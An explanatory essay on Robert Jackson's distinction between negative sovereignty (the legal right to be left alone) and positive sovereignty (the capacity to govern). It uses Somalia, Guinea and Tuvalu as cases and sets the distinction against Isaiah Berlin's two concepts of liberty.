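# Negative and positive sovereignty: the right to be left alone and the capacity to govern

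## What are negative and positive sovereignty?

Negative and positive sovereignty are terms from International Relations, the academic study of how states deal with one another. Negative sovereignty is a state's formal right to be free from outside interference. Positive sovereignty is a government's real ability to be its own master and provide for its population. The political scientist Robert H. Jackson gave the terms their present meanings in the article *Quasi-states, dual regimes, and neoclassical theory* (1987) and the book *Quasi-States* (1990). He wanted to explain how dozens of states, most of them former colonies, could survive even though their governments could do little for their people.

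Somalia is a clear present-day case. It became independent in 1960 and joined the United Nations the same year. Its central government collapsed in 1991, and for most of the next two decades nobody in the capital, Mogadishu, effectively governed the country. Somalia now has a federal government, but al-Shabaab, an armed Islamist group, has for years held much of the countryside in the south and centre, where it runs courts and collects taxes. Somaliland, in the north-west, declared independence in 1991. It has since built up its own police, currency and elected government, and the federal government does not police or tax it.

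Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations through all of this. In 2024 the General Assembly elected it to the Security Council for 2025 and 2026, in the same vote as Denmark. The two countries have the same legal standing as states but very different governments. In Jackson's terms, Somalia has negative sovereignty and only a little positive sovereignty. He calls such a state a quasi-state.

### Sovereignty, recognition and non-intervention

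Most definitions of sovereignty are variants of "supreme authority within a territory", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, captures what the word came to mean in early modern Europe. Authority includes the right to command people, which a gang that controls a street lacks even if it can make them obey. Supremacy within a territory goes together with independence from any outside authority. Bavaria has a parliament, a police force and schools, but it is not sovereign because its constitution falls within the larger German one.

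Recognition is other states' acceptance that an entity is a state and has a state's rights. It brings legal equality with other states, immunity for diplomats and the power to make treaties. Each government decides for itself whom to recognize, so recognition can be incomplete. Israel, for example, has been a UN member since 1949, but some other members still do not recognize it. Admission to the UN is nevertheless the nearest thing to a general certificate of statehood. It requires a recommendation from the Security Council and a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly.

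Non-intervention is the duty of states to stay out of one another's domestic affairs. It allows foreign help that a government has asked for. African Union soldiers have fought al-Shabaab in Somalia since 2007 with the government's consent, and Jackson observed in 1987 that nearly all foreign intervention in independent Black Africa up to then had come at a government's request. Only the recognized government can give or refuse that consent, however little of the country it controls.

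### Jackson's two definitions

Jackson defines negative sovereignty as a formal, legal freedom from outside interference. He modelled the idea on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's account of negative liberty, the area within which a person can act without obstruction by others. Greffrath (2017), in *Understanding the relationship between human rights abuse, state dysfunction and postcolonial sovereignty*, closely restates the definition and quotes Jackson's explanation that this freedom is formal because it is a legal entitlement, "and therefore something which the international society is capable of conferring".

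Greffrath calls negative sovereignty a passive attribute. It depends on what other states refrain from doing, so a state can hold it without doing anything or being able to do anything. It can therefore be transferred overnight, as it was when Britain gave it to Nigeria on 1 October 1960 with an Act of Parliament and a ceremony.

Positive sovereignty consists of the capabilities that enable a government to be its own master. Jackson models it on Berlin's positive liberty, or self-mastery. It is a substantive and political condition rather than a formal and legal one. A positively sovereign state enjoys the right of non-intervention and also has the means to protect its citizens and supply them with political goods, the things people expect from a government, such as security, law, schools and health care. An Act of Parliament cannot create these means, which depend on recruiting and paying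 police, training judges and collecting taxes over decades.

The definition combines the ability to decide with the ability to provide, which usually go together but not always. For example, when foreign donors buy the food, choose who receives it and run the clinics, people receive political goods that their own government has little say over.

In a note to the 1987 article, Jackson links negative sovereignty to entitlement and positive sovereignty to empowerment. Entitlement is a moral and legal right that a state either has or does not have, while empowerment is a political and sociological capability that varies. A country can have decent courts and bad hospitals, or an army that controls the cities but not the mountains. So it makes sense to ask how much positive sovereignty a state has, but it is odd to ask how much negative sovereignty it has. In the book's first chapter, *States and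 Quasi-States* (1990), Jackson argues that the society of states can easily enfranchise a new member but has great trouble empowering one. State-building, on his account, happens inside a country and takes a long time.

### From capacity first to status first

Near the start of that chapter of *Quasi-States*, Jackson invents a questioner who has never heard of the Second World War and cannot understand where all the colonies have gone. The questioner asks how the empires could free so many peoples, at such different stages of development, so soon. The answer is that it was relatively easy, "by transferring sovereignty to indigenous politicians". The exchange illustrates Jackson's historical claim that states used to show capacity before they received recognition, whereas after 1945 colonies were recognized first and capacity was supposed to follow.

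The United States is an example of the older order. Thirteen colonies declared independence in 1776, but France recognized them only in 1778, after the American victory at Saratoga, and Britain in 1783, after losing the war. Greffrath cites both this case and Japan, which kept its independence while Western empires took over much of Asia. In his 1945 version of the underlying rule, the jurist Hans Kelsen held that a national legal order becomes valid once it is effective on the whole and stops being valid when it loses that effectiveness. Applied strictly, this rule would have ended Somali statehood some time in the 1990s.

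Under this older practice, territories that did not count as sovereign could be colonies, protectorates under a foreign power's control, or mandates, which the League of Nations assigned to a foreign administrator after the First World War. Territories were supposed to be prepared for self-government before they became independent, and the colonial power judged when they were ready.

Decolonization ended both the tiers and the capacity test. The UN Charter of 1945 named the self-determination of peoples among the organization's purposes. In December 1960 the General Assembly went much further and directly rejected the capacity test. It declared in Resolution 1514 that nobody could justify putting off a colony's independence by claiming that its politics, economy, society or schools were not ready.

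The new practice had begun before the resolution. The Belgian Congo became independent on 30 June 1960. Its army mutinied within a week, and its richest province, Katanga, announced its secession on 11 July. The General Assembly nevertheless admitted the country in September. Article 4 of the Charter still requires new members to be able to carry out their obligations, so a kind of capacity test remains on paper, but the Assembly did not use it to exclude the Congo.

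The UN had 51 members in 1945 and 159 at the end of 1990, the year Jackson's book came out. It now has 193. Most of the first increase came from decolonization. About half of the second came from the break-up of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia rather than decolonization, so the present total is not a count of Jackson's cases.

Only colonies, within their colonial borders, could claim independence as a right. In 1964 the member states of the Organisation of African Unity pledged to respect the frontiers that existed when each of them became independent. Peoples inside those frontiers, or spread across several of them, had no such claim. Greffrath lists the Igbos, Tuaregs and Baganda among them, and attributes their exclusion to the accidents of imperial history. A colony could become a state without much capacity to govern, and that capacity was no longer sufficient for statehood. From 1965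 the white-minority government of Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe, ran an army, a civil service and a tax system, but no state formally recognized it because it had seized independence to keep the Black majority from power.

The older practice was less consistent than this contrast implies, because the capacity to govern was often not enough if the rulers were not European. Western governments and lawyers applied what they called a standard of civilization. Britain annexed the Asante kingdom, in present-day Ghana, at the start of the twentieth century after fighting it on and off since the 1820s, though the Asante had surely shown that they could govern and defend themselves. Nor was every recognized European state fully self-reliant. The great powers guaranteed Belgium's independence by treaty in 1839. Jackson is right that the rule of admission changed, but his argument is weaker if he means that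 the older members had all earned their places by merit.

He describes the result as two games of sovereignty played at once. In the old "hardball" game, states depend on their own strength. In the newer, softer game, former colonies have a right to exist and can claim assistance because they are weak, a condition that once invited conquest. The 1987 article says the basic rules now arguably favour the weak, for the first time in modern international history.

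This challenged realism, the school of International Relations that explains what states do mainly by power. Jackson reasoned that if governments that could not defend themselves kept their territory and their seats for decades, law and morality must sometimes work independently of power.

The German-born jurist Georg Schwarzenberger, a realist, used the terms negative and positive sovereignty before Jackson did, in a partly different sense. Later writers on quasi-states adopted Jackson's sense. The two men also disagreed about how much law can do. *The reality and power of international law* (Chas, 2024) describes Schwarzenberger as holding that the independence of states is a cornerstone of international law, but also that this law is mostly a law of power, which works smoothly as long as no major issue arises. His view implies that weak states will be protected only until strong states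 have a serious reason to end that protection. Jackson thought the norm protecting weak states had more influence of its own. The survival of the quasi-states up to 1990 is consistent with both views, since few of them had anything a great power would have thought worth conquering them for.

### Status and capacity side by side

Because status and capacity can vary separately, there are four combinations.

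| | Considerable capacity to govern | Little capacity to govern |
|---|---|---|
| **General recognition** | Denmark | Somalia |
| **Little or no recognition** | Somaliland | Azawad (northern Mali, 2012) |

The Fund for Peace's Fragile States Index for 2015, which Greffrath uses, ranked Somalia the second most fragile of 178 countries and Denmark the 175th. Tuareg rebels proclaimed the state of Azawad in northern Mali in April 2012. Nobody recognized it, and within months rival Islamist groups had driven the rebels out of the main towns.

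Somaliland is hard to place in the table. Knotter (2016) uses the term "geopolitical anomalies" for entities like this, which have state-like structures but lack the recognized rights of states. Somaliland's services are modest compared with Denmark's. It governs its territory more fully than Mogadishu governs the rest of Somalia, yet almost no state recognizes it. Judged by capacity alone, it would have a better claim to statehood than Somalia, to which it legally belongs. However, it does not quite have positive sovereignty as Jackson defines it, because his definition includes the right of non-intervention as well as the ability to govern. Strictly, the table's columns measure only the part of positive sovereignty that a government can have without recognition from other states.

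The rows are also approximate. Jackson treats the right as all or nothing, which fits UN membership well but recognition by individual governments less well. Many states recognize Kosovo, for instance, but many do not, and it has no UN seat.

The capacity to govern also differs from strength against other states. Greffrath points out that Denmark, Luxembourg, Singapore and New Zealand are dwarfed by a neighbour or regional power, yet provide for their populations as well as any state and better than most. But governing well does not stop an invading army. Germany invaded Denmark on the morning of 9 April 1940, and the Danish government gave in within hours.

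Somalia and Denmark both have stronger neighbors and the same right to be left alone, which is negative sovereignty. Denmark also has a great deal of positive sovereignty, the capacity to govern, while Somalia has little. The right depends on the restraint of stronger states, which can also overrun a capable government. How much is each kind of sovereignty worth to a party much weaker than those around it?

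## Does Berlin's idea of liberty carry over from persons to states?

Guinea, in West Africa, became independent four weeks before Isaiah Berlin gave his inaugural lecture at Oxford on 31 October 1958. More than nine in ten Guineans who voted had rejected a constitution that would have kept the country in a French-led community. Their leader, Sékou Touré, had told Charles de Gaulle that Guineans preferred poverty in freedom to riches in slavery. France then ended its aid and withdrew most of its teachers, doctors and administrators, some of whom took files and equipment with them. Guinea had gained negative sovereignty but lost much of its already limited capacity to govern.

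Jackson modelled positive sovereignty on Berlin's positive liberty, which implies that a government without means lacks a kind of freedom. By that reasoning, that loss made Guinea less free as well as poorer. Berlin's own text mostly supports the view that it only made Guinea poorer.

### Berlin's two questions

*Two Concepts of Liberty* (Berlin, 1958) distinguishes negative from positive liberty. A person or group has more negative liberty when others leave them a larger area in which to act without interference. Positive liberty depends on who or what controls their decisions, and people have it when they are their own masters.

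The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Positive and Negative Liberty* illustrates the difference with a driver who turns left and then right through an empty town. Nobody blocks the roads, so the driver has plenty of negative liberty. But the driver has little positive liberty, being addicted to cigarettes and racing to a tobacconist before it closes, despite knowing that the detour will probably mean missing an important train.

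In politics, too, people can have one kind of liberty without the other. A despot may leave his subjects free to do a great deal. Berlin thinks it arguable that minorities and people of creative genius had more of this freedom under Frederick the Great of Prussia, whom no Prussian had chosen, than in many democracies. Conversely, a democratic majority can forbid many things to people who had a vote on the matter.

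Both of Berlin's questions make sense for states, and the first covers groups of people as well as single persons. From 1900 to 1970 Tonga was under British protection. Britain handled its foreign relations while Tongan monarchs governed most of its internal affairs, so Tonga had considerable room to act but was not fully its own master. Denmark today has less room to act in some matters because it must apply European Union law, but Danish ministers vote on much of that law and Denmark could leave the Union. Jackson was therefore entitled to ask Berlin's questions about states, though the answers raise difficulties.

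### Coercion in the name of freedom

Berlin valued both kinds of liberty but thought the positive kind easier to abuse. The abuse starts from the harmless idea that people can be slaves to their own passions as well as to other people. This idea divides a person into a higher self, which reasons and plans, and a lower self, which ought to obey. Someone then claims to know what the higher self wants, or identifies it with something larger, such as a church or a nation. They can then easily justify forcing people to do what they would do if they were wiser, and call the result their freedom.

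Berlin accepts that it is sometimes right to coerce people for a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they knew more. But he rejects the further claim that their "real" selves have already agreed to it, so it is not coercion at all.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, republished in *Four Essays on Liberty*, Berlin (1969) says colonial administrators were among those who argued that people must be compelled now and would see the reasons later. He traces this argument to the German philosopher Johann Gottlieb Fichte, who applied it to teachers and pupils. Article 22 of the League of Nations Covenant of 1919 contained a similar idea. It described the inhabitants of former German and Ottoman territories as peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" and put them under the tutelage of "advanced nations".

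Colonial powers that claimed to be teaching their colonies to govern themselves also decided when the colonies were ready. In 1955 the Belgian scholar Jef van Bilsen proposed a thirty-year plan for self-government in Belgium's African territories, and colonial officials attacked him for going too fast. The Congo became independent less than five years later.

Tutelage matches only part of Berlin's account, though. Officials mostly said that foreign rule would make people fit for freedom one day, which admits the coercion. They rarely claimed that the people they ruled were already free. Tutelage also didn't need the positive idea of liberty. John Stuart Mill, one of Berlin's chief examples of a thinker who wanted freedom from interference, worked for the East India Company for 35 years. In *On Liberty* (1859) he called despotism a legitimate way to govern "barbarians" if it aimed at their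 improvement. He made liberty depend on the capacity to use it well, the test that the UN General Assembly rejected in 1960.

### Liberty and the means to use it

Berlin holds that only other people can take away a person's political liberty. "Mere incapacity to attain a goal is not lack of political freedom," he writes. Someone who cannot jump ten feet into the air, or cannot read because of blindness, is not a slave for that reason.

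Berlin applies this to an old remark that freedom for an Oxford don is very different from freedom for an Egyptian peasant. He agrees that the peasant needs clothes or medicine more urgently than personal liberty, but argues that the liberty the peasant needs, now or later, is the same one professors and millionaires need. In his introduction to the 1969 essays, he added that people too poor or too ignorant to use their legal rights still have them, though the rights may be worth nothing to them.

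On this view, Guinea in 1959 was free to run its schools but lacked the teachers. Counting the teachers under positive liberty instead does not help Jackson much, because Berlin's positive liberty concerns who decides, not what means they have. A paralysed woman who makes all her own decisions is her own master. So is a finance minister with an almost empty treasury, as long as no foreign creditor or ambassador tells him how to spend what is left. Jackson's positive sovereignty combines the ability to decide with the ability to provide, and only the ability to decide comes from Berlin.

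Berlin still leaves Jackson two openings, one of which is in his discussion of poverty. Berlin says that someone who cannot afford bread may reasonably complain of a lack of freedom if other people made the arrangements that keep that person poor, even unintentionally. Whether a poor person is unfree therefore depends on a theory of what causes the poverty. Guinea had a fairly good case on these terms. French officials who carried off equipment were interfering with the new government by any standard. It is less clear that France interfered by ending its aid, since withholding a gift is not usually coercion, but the colony's schools and hospitals depended on French staff because France had set them up that way.

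Berlin's note on how to measure negative liberty gives another possible reason to count a state's lack of capacity as a lack of liberty. He lists several things that the extent of negative liberty seems to depend on, including how easy or difficult each possible action is. If difficulty counts, a shortage of teachers reduces Guinea's liberty. Berlin does not try to reconcile the note with his view that being unable to jump very high, or to read because of blindness, is not a lack of political liberty, and it is hard to see how he could.

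Positive sovereignty has a better precursor in the Victorian philosopher T. H. Green, who described true freedom as the greatest power for all members of society to make the best of themselves. Dimova-Cookson, in *Defending Isaiah Berlin's Distinctions between Negative and Positive Freedoms*, argues that Green and Jean-Jacques Rousseau treated social justice and the conditions of liberty as part of liberty itself. She thinks this is a fairer picture of positive liberty in society than the totalitarian one that Berlin stressed. If she is right, there is a respectable tradition in which schools and clinics count towards freedom. Berlin opposed that tradition. He called Green a genuine liberal but warned that many tyrants could use his formula.

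Whether capacity counts as a kind of freedom matters in practice. Suppose a foreign administration had taken over Guinea's schools in 1959 and run them well. If capacity is a kind of freedom, its officials could have claimed that they were making Guinea freer by governing it. If capacity is only a condition for using freedom, they would have had to admit that they had taken some of Guinea's liberty in exchange for better schools. The exchange might still have been worth it, but everyone could have seen the loss of liberty. This seems a good reason to prefer Berlin's usage to Jackson's, even for people who care more about schools than about independence.

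### The wish for recognition

Guinea joined the United Nations on 12 December 1958. Membership did not bring back any of the teachers the country had lost, which raises the question of what Guineans had wanted from independence if not better government.

Berlin's answer is in the part of the lecture called "The Search for Status". Oppressed classes and nationalities, he writes, often want neither more room to act nor more equal opportunities. They want others to recognize them as an independent source of action, with a will of their own, and to stop educating and guiding them, "with however light a hand". He says that a citizen of a newly liberated Asian or African state may complain less about rough treatment by his own people than he once did about a just and well-meaning administrator from outside. (The administrator is a flattering portrait. Forced labour was legal in French West Africa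 until 1946.)

Berlin takes this wish seriously but refuses to call it a wish for either negative or positive liberty. He thinks it is closer to solidarity and fraternity. People who confuse it with liberty can end up obeying a dictator while claiming that he has freed them. Berlin put the distinction most bluntly at the end of a 1959 radio version, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Corrections to Liberty*: "status is one thing, liberty another; recognition is not the same as non-interference."

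Jackson's negative sovereignty joins two things that Berlin separates, status and freedom from interference. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, would have had negative liberty but no status. A state can also have one without the other. When German troops occupied Denmark in 1940, Denmark kept its rights as a state but lost most of its freedom from interference. Somaliland has had few foreign troops or officials telling it what to do, but almost nobody recognizes it as a state.

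Jackson's negative sovereignty is all or nothing, which is another sign that it is more like a status. Negative liberty, by contrast, comes in degrees. Berlin says that the wider the area of non-interference, the wider the freedom, and he judges that the average Swede of his day was a good deal freer than the average Romanian. Negative sovereignty is more like citizenship in this respect. Police harassment violates people's rights as citizens, but it doesn't make them any less citizens.

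Berlin separates liberty from status less sharply in the lecture than in the radio version. In the lecture he concedes that the desire for status "entails negative freedom for the entire group", since a nation that takes orders from outsiders lacks the standing it wants. He even allows that one might call the goal a hybrid form of freedom. These concessions give some support to Jackson's comparison of negative sovereignty with negative liberty. Negative sovereignty is best understood as a legal status that includes a claim to be left alone, and the comparison holds for the claim but not for the status.

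Many new governments probably cared most about sovereign status. It gave their leaders a seat, a vote and an equal title among people who had recently treated them as pupils. A theory that counted only interference could not easily explain why so many people welcomed independence even where it brought them harsher rulers.

### Whose freedom?

Diallo Telli was Guinea's first ambassador to the United Nations and later the first secretary-general of the Organisation of African Unity. In 1976 Touré's government accused him of plotting against it. He died the next year in Camp Boiro, a prison in the capital, after his jailers deprived him of food and water. Throughout his imprisonment, Guinea still had the right to non-interference that he had represented at the United Nations.

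Berlin discusses this danger through Benjamin Constant, the French liberal who lived through the Revolution. Constant said that an uprising that transfers unlimited authority from one set of hands to another only moves the burden of slavery. In a passage on Constant that is missing from the printed lecture but reproduced by the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library, Berlin describes the ancient city whose citizens voted on war and peace but could not choose their own religion. The musician Terpander could not add a string to his lyre without offending the state. Such a city was its own master, but its citizens had almost no private freedom.

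Berlin's warnings about the "real" self concern positive liberty, but he adds that negative liberty can be manipulated in the same way, and this is the point most damaging to Jackson's analogy. The self that others must leave alone can be redefined from a person with ordinary wishes to a larger being, such as "a state, a class, a nation". A ruler does this when he answers every criticism of his prisons by citing non-intervention, because he is using the state's freedom to deny freedom to the people inside it.

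There is still a case for speaking of a state's freedom. States do some of the things that agents do, such as signing treaties and owing debts that outlast the politicians who incurred them, and other governments can threaten or obstruct them. Berlin thought it shallow to dismiss all comparisons between individuals and groups as fallacies. He also thought that a desire for positive freedom was central to the most morally just national movements of his time.

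The harder problem is why a state's freedom should matter. Unlike a person, a state has no life of its own to lead and cannot suffer when others obstruct it, so its freedom is valuable for what it does for the people in it. Charles Beitz argued along these lines in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that a state's claim to be left alone depends on how just its institutions are. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), Michael Walzer had defended a stronger presumption against intervention. He thought that a political community has a common life that its members must work out for themselves, and that foreigners are rarely in a position to judge it.

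These positions are closer than they look, because both men ground the rights of states in the interests or rights of persons. They disagree about how bad a government must be before outsiders may disregard its claim, and about how well outsiders can judge that. Neither has to assume that Guinea itself was a kind of person whose freedom mattered for its own sake. Jackson can also describe the rules that states follow without this assumption, but he would need it to argue that negative sovereignty is good for a state in the way that negative liberty is good for a person.

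### One formula for both

The American philosopher Gerald MacCallum denied that there are two concepts of liberty. In *Negative and Positive Freedom* (1967), he argued that every complete statement about freedom has the same form: X is free from Y to do or become Z, where X is an agent and Y is an obstacle. He thought that philosophers who seem to be arguing about different kinds of freedom actually disagree about what X, Y and Z can be.

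Let X be the government of Guinea, and let Z be running the country's schools on its own terms. The formula gives two statements, depending on the obstacle:

- The government of Guinea is free from French control to run its schools on its own terms.
- The government of Guinea is free from lack of revenue to run its schools on its own terms.

The first statement became true at independence. The second was false afterwards, and more clearly so once French money stopped. Jackson would say that Guinea had gained negative sovereignty but lacked positive sovereignty. MacCallum could describe the same facts with one concept and two obstacles, and he could add further obstacles, such as disease or civil war, without a new kind of sovereignty for each. The formula also covers the problem of Diallo Telli. If X is a Guinean citizen instead of the government, Y is the government's police and Z is open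 criticism of the president, the resulting statement was false for most of Touré's rule.

The formula is useful because anyone using it to say that a country is free must explain who is free, from what, and to do what. But it does not settle whether lack of revenue can count as the "from what". Any inability can be made to look like an obstacle by describing it as a lack of something, and people would then be unfree to fly because they lack wings. Berlin cites the French philosopher Helvétius for the opposite view, that being unable to fly like an eagle is not a lack of freedom. Choosing between these views requires a theory of what counts as an obstacle, which is much of what Berlin and his opponents disagreed about.

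In his 1969 introduction, Berlin replied to MacCallum's formula that a man struggling against his chains, or a people against its enslavement, need not have any further aim. This seems true of many Guinean voters in 1958. MacCallum could answer that they wanted at least to decide things for themselves, which is an aim, though a vague one.

Other defenders of two concepts have concentrated on positive liberty. In *A Third Concept of Liberty*, published in the London Review of Books, the historian Quentin Skinner credits Berlin with showing that there are two rival and incommensurable concepts. Dimova-Cookson reports Skinner's view that the division makes sense if positive liberty means self-realization. She names Thomas Baldwin, Charles Taylor and John Christman as other defenders of some such distinction, although she thinks political theorists since Berlin have been more critical of it than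 approving. Removing obstacles may make self-realization possible, but a person must still achieve it.

Positive sovereignty is an achievement in this sense. A government has it when schools are teaching and courts are hearing cases, which freedom from interference does not guarantee. Two concepts of sovereignty therefore survive MacCallum's argument. The best reason for keeping them apart is still Jackson's point that other states can confer the right to be left alone but not the capacity to govern, and that point does not depend on Berlin.

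### Ronzoni's case for positive sovereignty

Even if capacity is a condition for using liberty rather than a liberty itself, it may be what makes the liberty worth having. Berlin makes this point when he asks what freedom is worth without adequate conditions for its use. The political theorist Miriam Ronzoni bases a defence of positive sovereignty on a similar idea.

Social liberals and liberal nationalists often complain that cosmopolitans, who would give more weight to global justice and less to borders, neglect the value of sovereignty and self-determination. In *Two conceptions of state sovereignty and their implications for global institutional design*, Ronzoni (2012) does not dispute this value, but replies that the critics' mainly negative idea of sovereignty is too narrow for their own purposes. She argues that they should pay more attention to its positive aspects, by which she means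 a state's capacity to solve its internal problems and to make meaningful choices of its own on a range of national issues.

Her argument depends on the fact that outside forces can reduce this capacity while the legal right stays intact. Suppose that companies in a country report profits of 100, and the government taxes them at 30 per cent and collects 30. A neighbour then cuts its rate to 10 per cent, and the companies move 80 of their profits there on paper. If the government keeps its rate, it collects 6. If it matches the neighbour and all the profits come back, it collects 10. Nobody has crossed its border or questioned its right to set any rate it likes, but it can no longer raise the 30 that paid for its hospitals. Something like this has been happening on a large scale. Among the countries the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development tracks, the average headline corporate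 tax rate fell from about 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in 2023.

This case fits Berlin's text better than Guinea's missing teachers do. Unlike blindness or the lack of wings, the shortage of revenue results from other people's decisions, and Berlin does not require that they intended the harm. Someone who accepts his test can therefore agree with Ronzoni that an outside force has made the government less free, not merely poorer.

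Her defence therefore covers only some of Jackson's quasi-states, or only some of their troubles. If a government has little revenue because tax havens and foreign companies have drained it away, its people have the complaint she describes. But if the president's family has stolen the money, or rebels hold the mines, the government is just as unable to govern, though outside forces may have had little to do with it. Most real cases are mixed. Congolese politicians and foreign mining companies have both profited from the Congo, often together.

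Ronzoni concludes that, in present global conditions, states can exercise sovereignty in a meaningful way only if supranational institutions have limited but significant sovereign powers of their own. This sounds paradoxical, because states would be giving up sovereignty in order to have it. Berlin would have objected to that description. "A sacrifice is not an increase in what is being sacrificed," he writes of people who give up liberty for the sake of equality. Ronzoni can accept this point and still recommend that states give up some freedom for something they may value more. A country that accepts a binding minimum tax rate loses the freedom to set a lower one, but if its neighbours are bound as well, it can again choose to tax at 25 per cent and pay for its hospitals.

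A weak state would also need to know who will run the institution, which is Berlin's question about positive liberty applied to states. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum tax rate of 15 per cent for large multinational companies, an arrangement much looser than the institutions Ronzoni has in mind. Kenya and Nigeria took part in the talks but declined to join. Nigerian officials objected that the rules, which richer countries had done the most to shape, would bring countries like theirs too little revenue.

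## What does negative sovereignty give a state that cannot defend itself?

Kenya and Nigeria could decline the minimum tax because no state has to join a treaty against its will. Tuvalu has the same freedom, though it has no army, fewer than ten thousand people and only 26 square kilometres of land across nine small Pacific islands. A foreign navy could probably take its capital with a single warship, but none has tried since Tuvalu became independent from Britain in 1978. Negative sovereignty may be part of the reason, and it also brings Tuvalu a good deal of money.

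### A claim on other states' restraint

Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter makes all members sovereign equals, so Tuvalu has the same right to be left alone as China. Article 2(4) obliges members to refrain from threatening or using force against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state. Article 2(7) bars the UN itself from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, except when the Security Council takes enforcement action against a threat to the peace. Tuvalu owes other states the same restraint, though it has little ability to use force against them.

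Later resolutions defined who could have this right and what it covered. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), which rejected the capacity test, opened the right to every colony. The United Nations yearbook for that year records 89 votes in favour, none against and 9 abstentions. Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and the United States were among the abstainers.

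Five years later the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Inadmissibility of Intervention in the Domestic Affairs of States* (1965) covered much more than armed attack. It declared that no state had the right to intervene in another's affairs, directly or indirectly, "for any reason whatever". States were not to use economic or political pressure to make another state give up control of its sovereign rights, or to finance, arm or even tolerate groups trying to overthrow its government by force.

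The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations and Co-operation* (1970), adopted without a vote, repeated most of this and added that states must not recognize any territory taken by force as legally acquired. For most of history, the law had instead given a successful conqueror legal title to the land it seized, a rule described in *Aggressive Conquest and Territorial Title*, published by Clio-online.

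General Assembly resolutions do not bind states in the way treaties do, and courts have read the duty of non-intervention more narrowly than the Assembly wrote it. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. But it did not accept that the American trade embargo and aid cuts breached the duty. By that standard, France was free to end its aid to Guinea in 1958, even if Guinean schools suffered as a result.

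The United States rejected the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. A later Nicaraguan government, on better terms with Washington, dropped the claim for compensation. Nicaragua never collected any money, even though its legal victory was about as complete as a small state can expect over a large one.

The Security Council can order sanctions or authorize states to use force, but it has no army, and any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Other states may help a victim of armed attack defend itself, but the Charter does not require them to unless the Council decides that they must. Tuvalu therefore has a right to be left alone by more than 190 governments, but hardly any claim to their help if one of them violates that right.

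A government can also lose international recognition. The UN has never expelled a member, but in 1971 the General Assembly gave China's seat to the communist government in Beijing. The government in Taiwan lost the seat without losing any territory, and most states that still recognized it soon recognized the government in Beijing instead. It governs Taiwan very capably today, but only about a dozen states recognize it.

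### What a state can sell

Negative sovereignty gives a state legal powers that no company or private person has. A state can sign treaties, vote in international organizations, issue passports, register ships and borrow money that later governments must repay. It can also exclude foreign fishing fleets from a large area of sea. Others will pay for many of these things, so a state can earn money from its status even if it produces little.

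Tuvalu does this more than most. The IMF's *Tuvalu 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2025) breaks down what its government received in 2024.

| Source | Million Australian dollars | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing licences | 38.1 | 40.4% |
| Grants | 23.8 | 25.3% |
| Taxes | 14.5 | 15.4% |
| The .tv internet domain | 11.2 | 11.9% |
| Other | 6.6 | 7.0% |
| Total | 94.2 | 100% |

The domain exists because international lists of countries and territories give Tuvalu the two-letter code TV, which appeals to video companies. The domain earned the government more than A$1,100 for each inhabitant in 2024. The IMF projected that this income would fall to A$10.1 million in 2025, or about 9 per cent of revenue, and recover to A$11.2 million in 2026. In 2000, money from the domain helped Tuvalu pay the costs of joining the UN, another benefit of its status.

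The domain is an imperfect example, because a place does not have to be sovereign to have one. The government of Anguilla, a British territory in the Caribbean, earned about a fifth of its revenue in 2023 from the domain .ai. Fishing licences depend more closely on statehood. Under the law of the sea, a coastal state controls the fish within 200 nautical miles of its shores, an area that in Tuvalu's case is almost thirty thousand times the size of its land. Tuvalu has one patrol boat, a gift from Australia, to guard this area. Foreign fleets pay mainly because their own governments accept Tuvalu's right to sell the fish.

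A state can also sell its votes and diplomatic recognition, though governments seldom admit to buying them. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006) that American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59 per cent while it held one of the Council's temporary seats. Tuvalu recognizes Taiwan, which gives it aid. In 2011 it also recognized Abkhazia and South Ossetia, which had broken away from Georgia with Russian support, but it withdrew that recognition in 2014.

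The trade works even for governments that control almost nothing. Liberia has one of the largest merchant fleets in the world on paper, because foreign shipowners register there for low fees and light rules. A company in the American state of Virginia runs the registry. During Liberia's civil war in the 1990s, when the recognized government held little more than the capital, fees from ships provided much of its income. (Mongolia, which has no coast, has a ship registry too.)

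Buyers can lose interest, however, if other states stop honouring what they have bought. Vanuatu sells citizenship, and its government reported in its 2026 budget speech that revenue from these sales had reached 10,362 million vatu by the middle of 2025. That is about 7 per cent of the country's annual output, based on other figures in the speech. A Vanuatu passport was attractive partly because it let holders enter most of Europe without a visa. The European Union ended that privilege in December 2024 because of the sales.

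Recognition can matter a great deal to a government that is short of money, because it affects where the government can borrow. Somaliland cannot join the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, so it cannot borrow from them. Somalia can borrow from both, and in December 2023 its creditors agreed to cancel about $4.5 billion of its debt.

A state can even trade away part of its freedom of action. In a treaty that took effect in 2024, Australia promised to help Tuvalu if it suffered a natural disaster or military aggression, and to keep treating it as a state if the sea covers its land. In return, Tuvalu must get Australia's agreement before it makes security arrangements with anyone else. According to the IMF, Australia has committed more than A$150 million, about 175 per cent of Tuvalu's annual GDP, and admits 280 Tuvaluans a year as permanent residents. More than 80 per cent of the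 population entered the first ballot for those places.

The treaty gives Tuvalu a promise of defence, which negative sovereignty alone does not include. Tuvalu had something to offer in exchange only because other states, including China, would have needed its permission for a port or a base.

### How often states have died

Money is of little use to a government if a neighbour conquers it. In *The Return of Conquest?*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2022) defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state disappeared every three years on average, and about a quarter of the states that existed in that period died violently. Prussia, Russia and Austria had already divided up Poland by 1795, and Japan annexed Korea in 1910.

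There were about a third as many states then as now. If today's states faced the same risk, roughly one would disappear every year. But after 1945, conquest of a whole state became rare. North Vietnam took over South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, more than thirty years had passed since any state had tried to absorb another recognized state completely.

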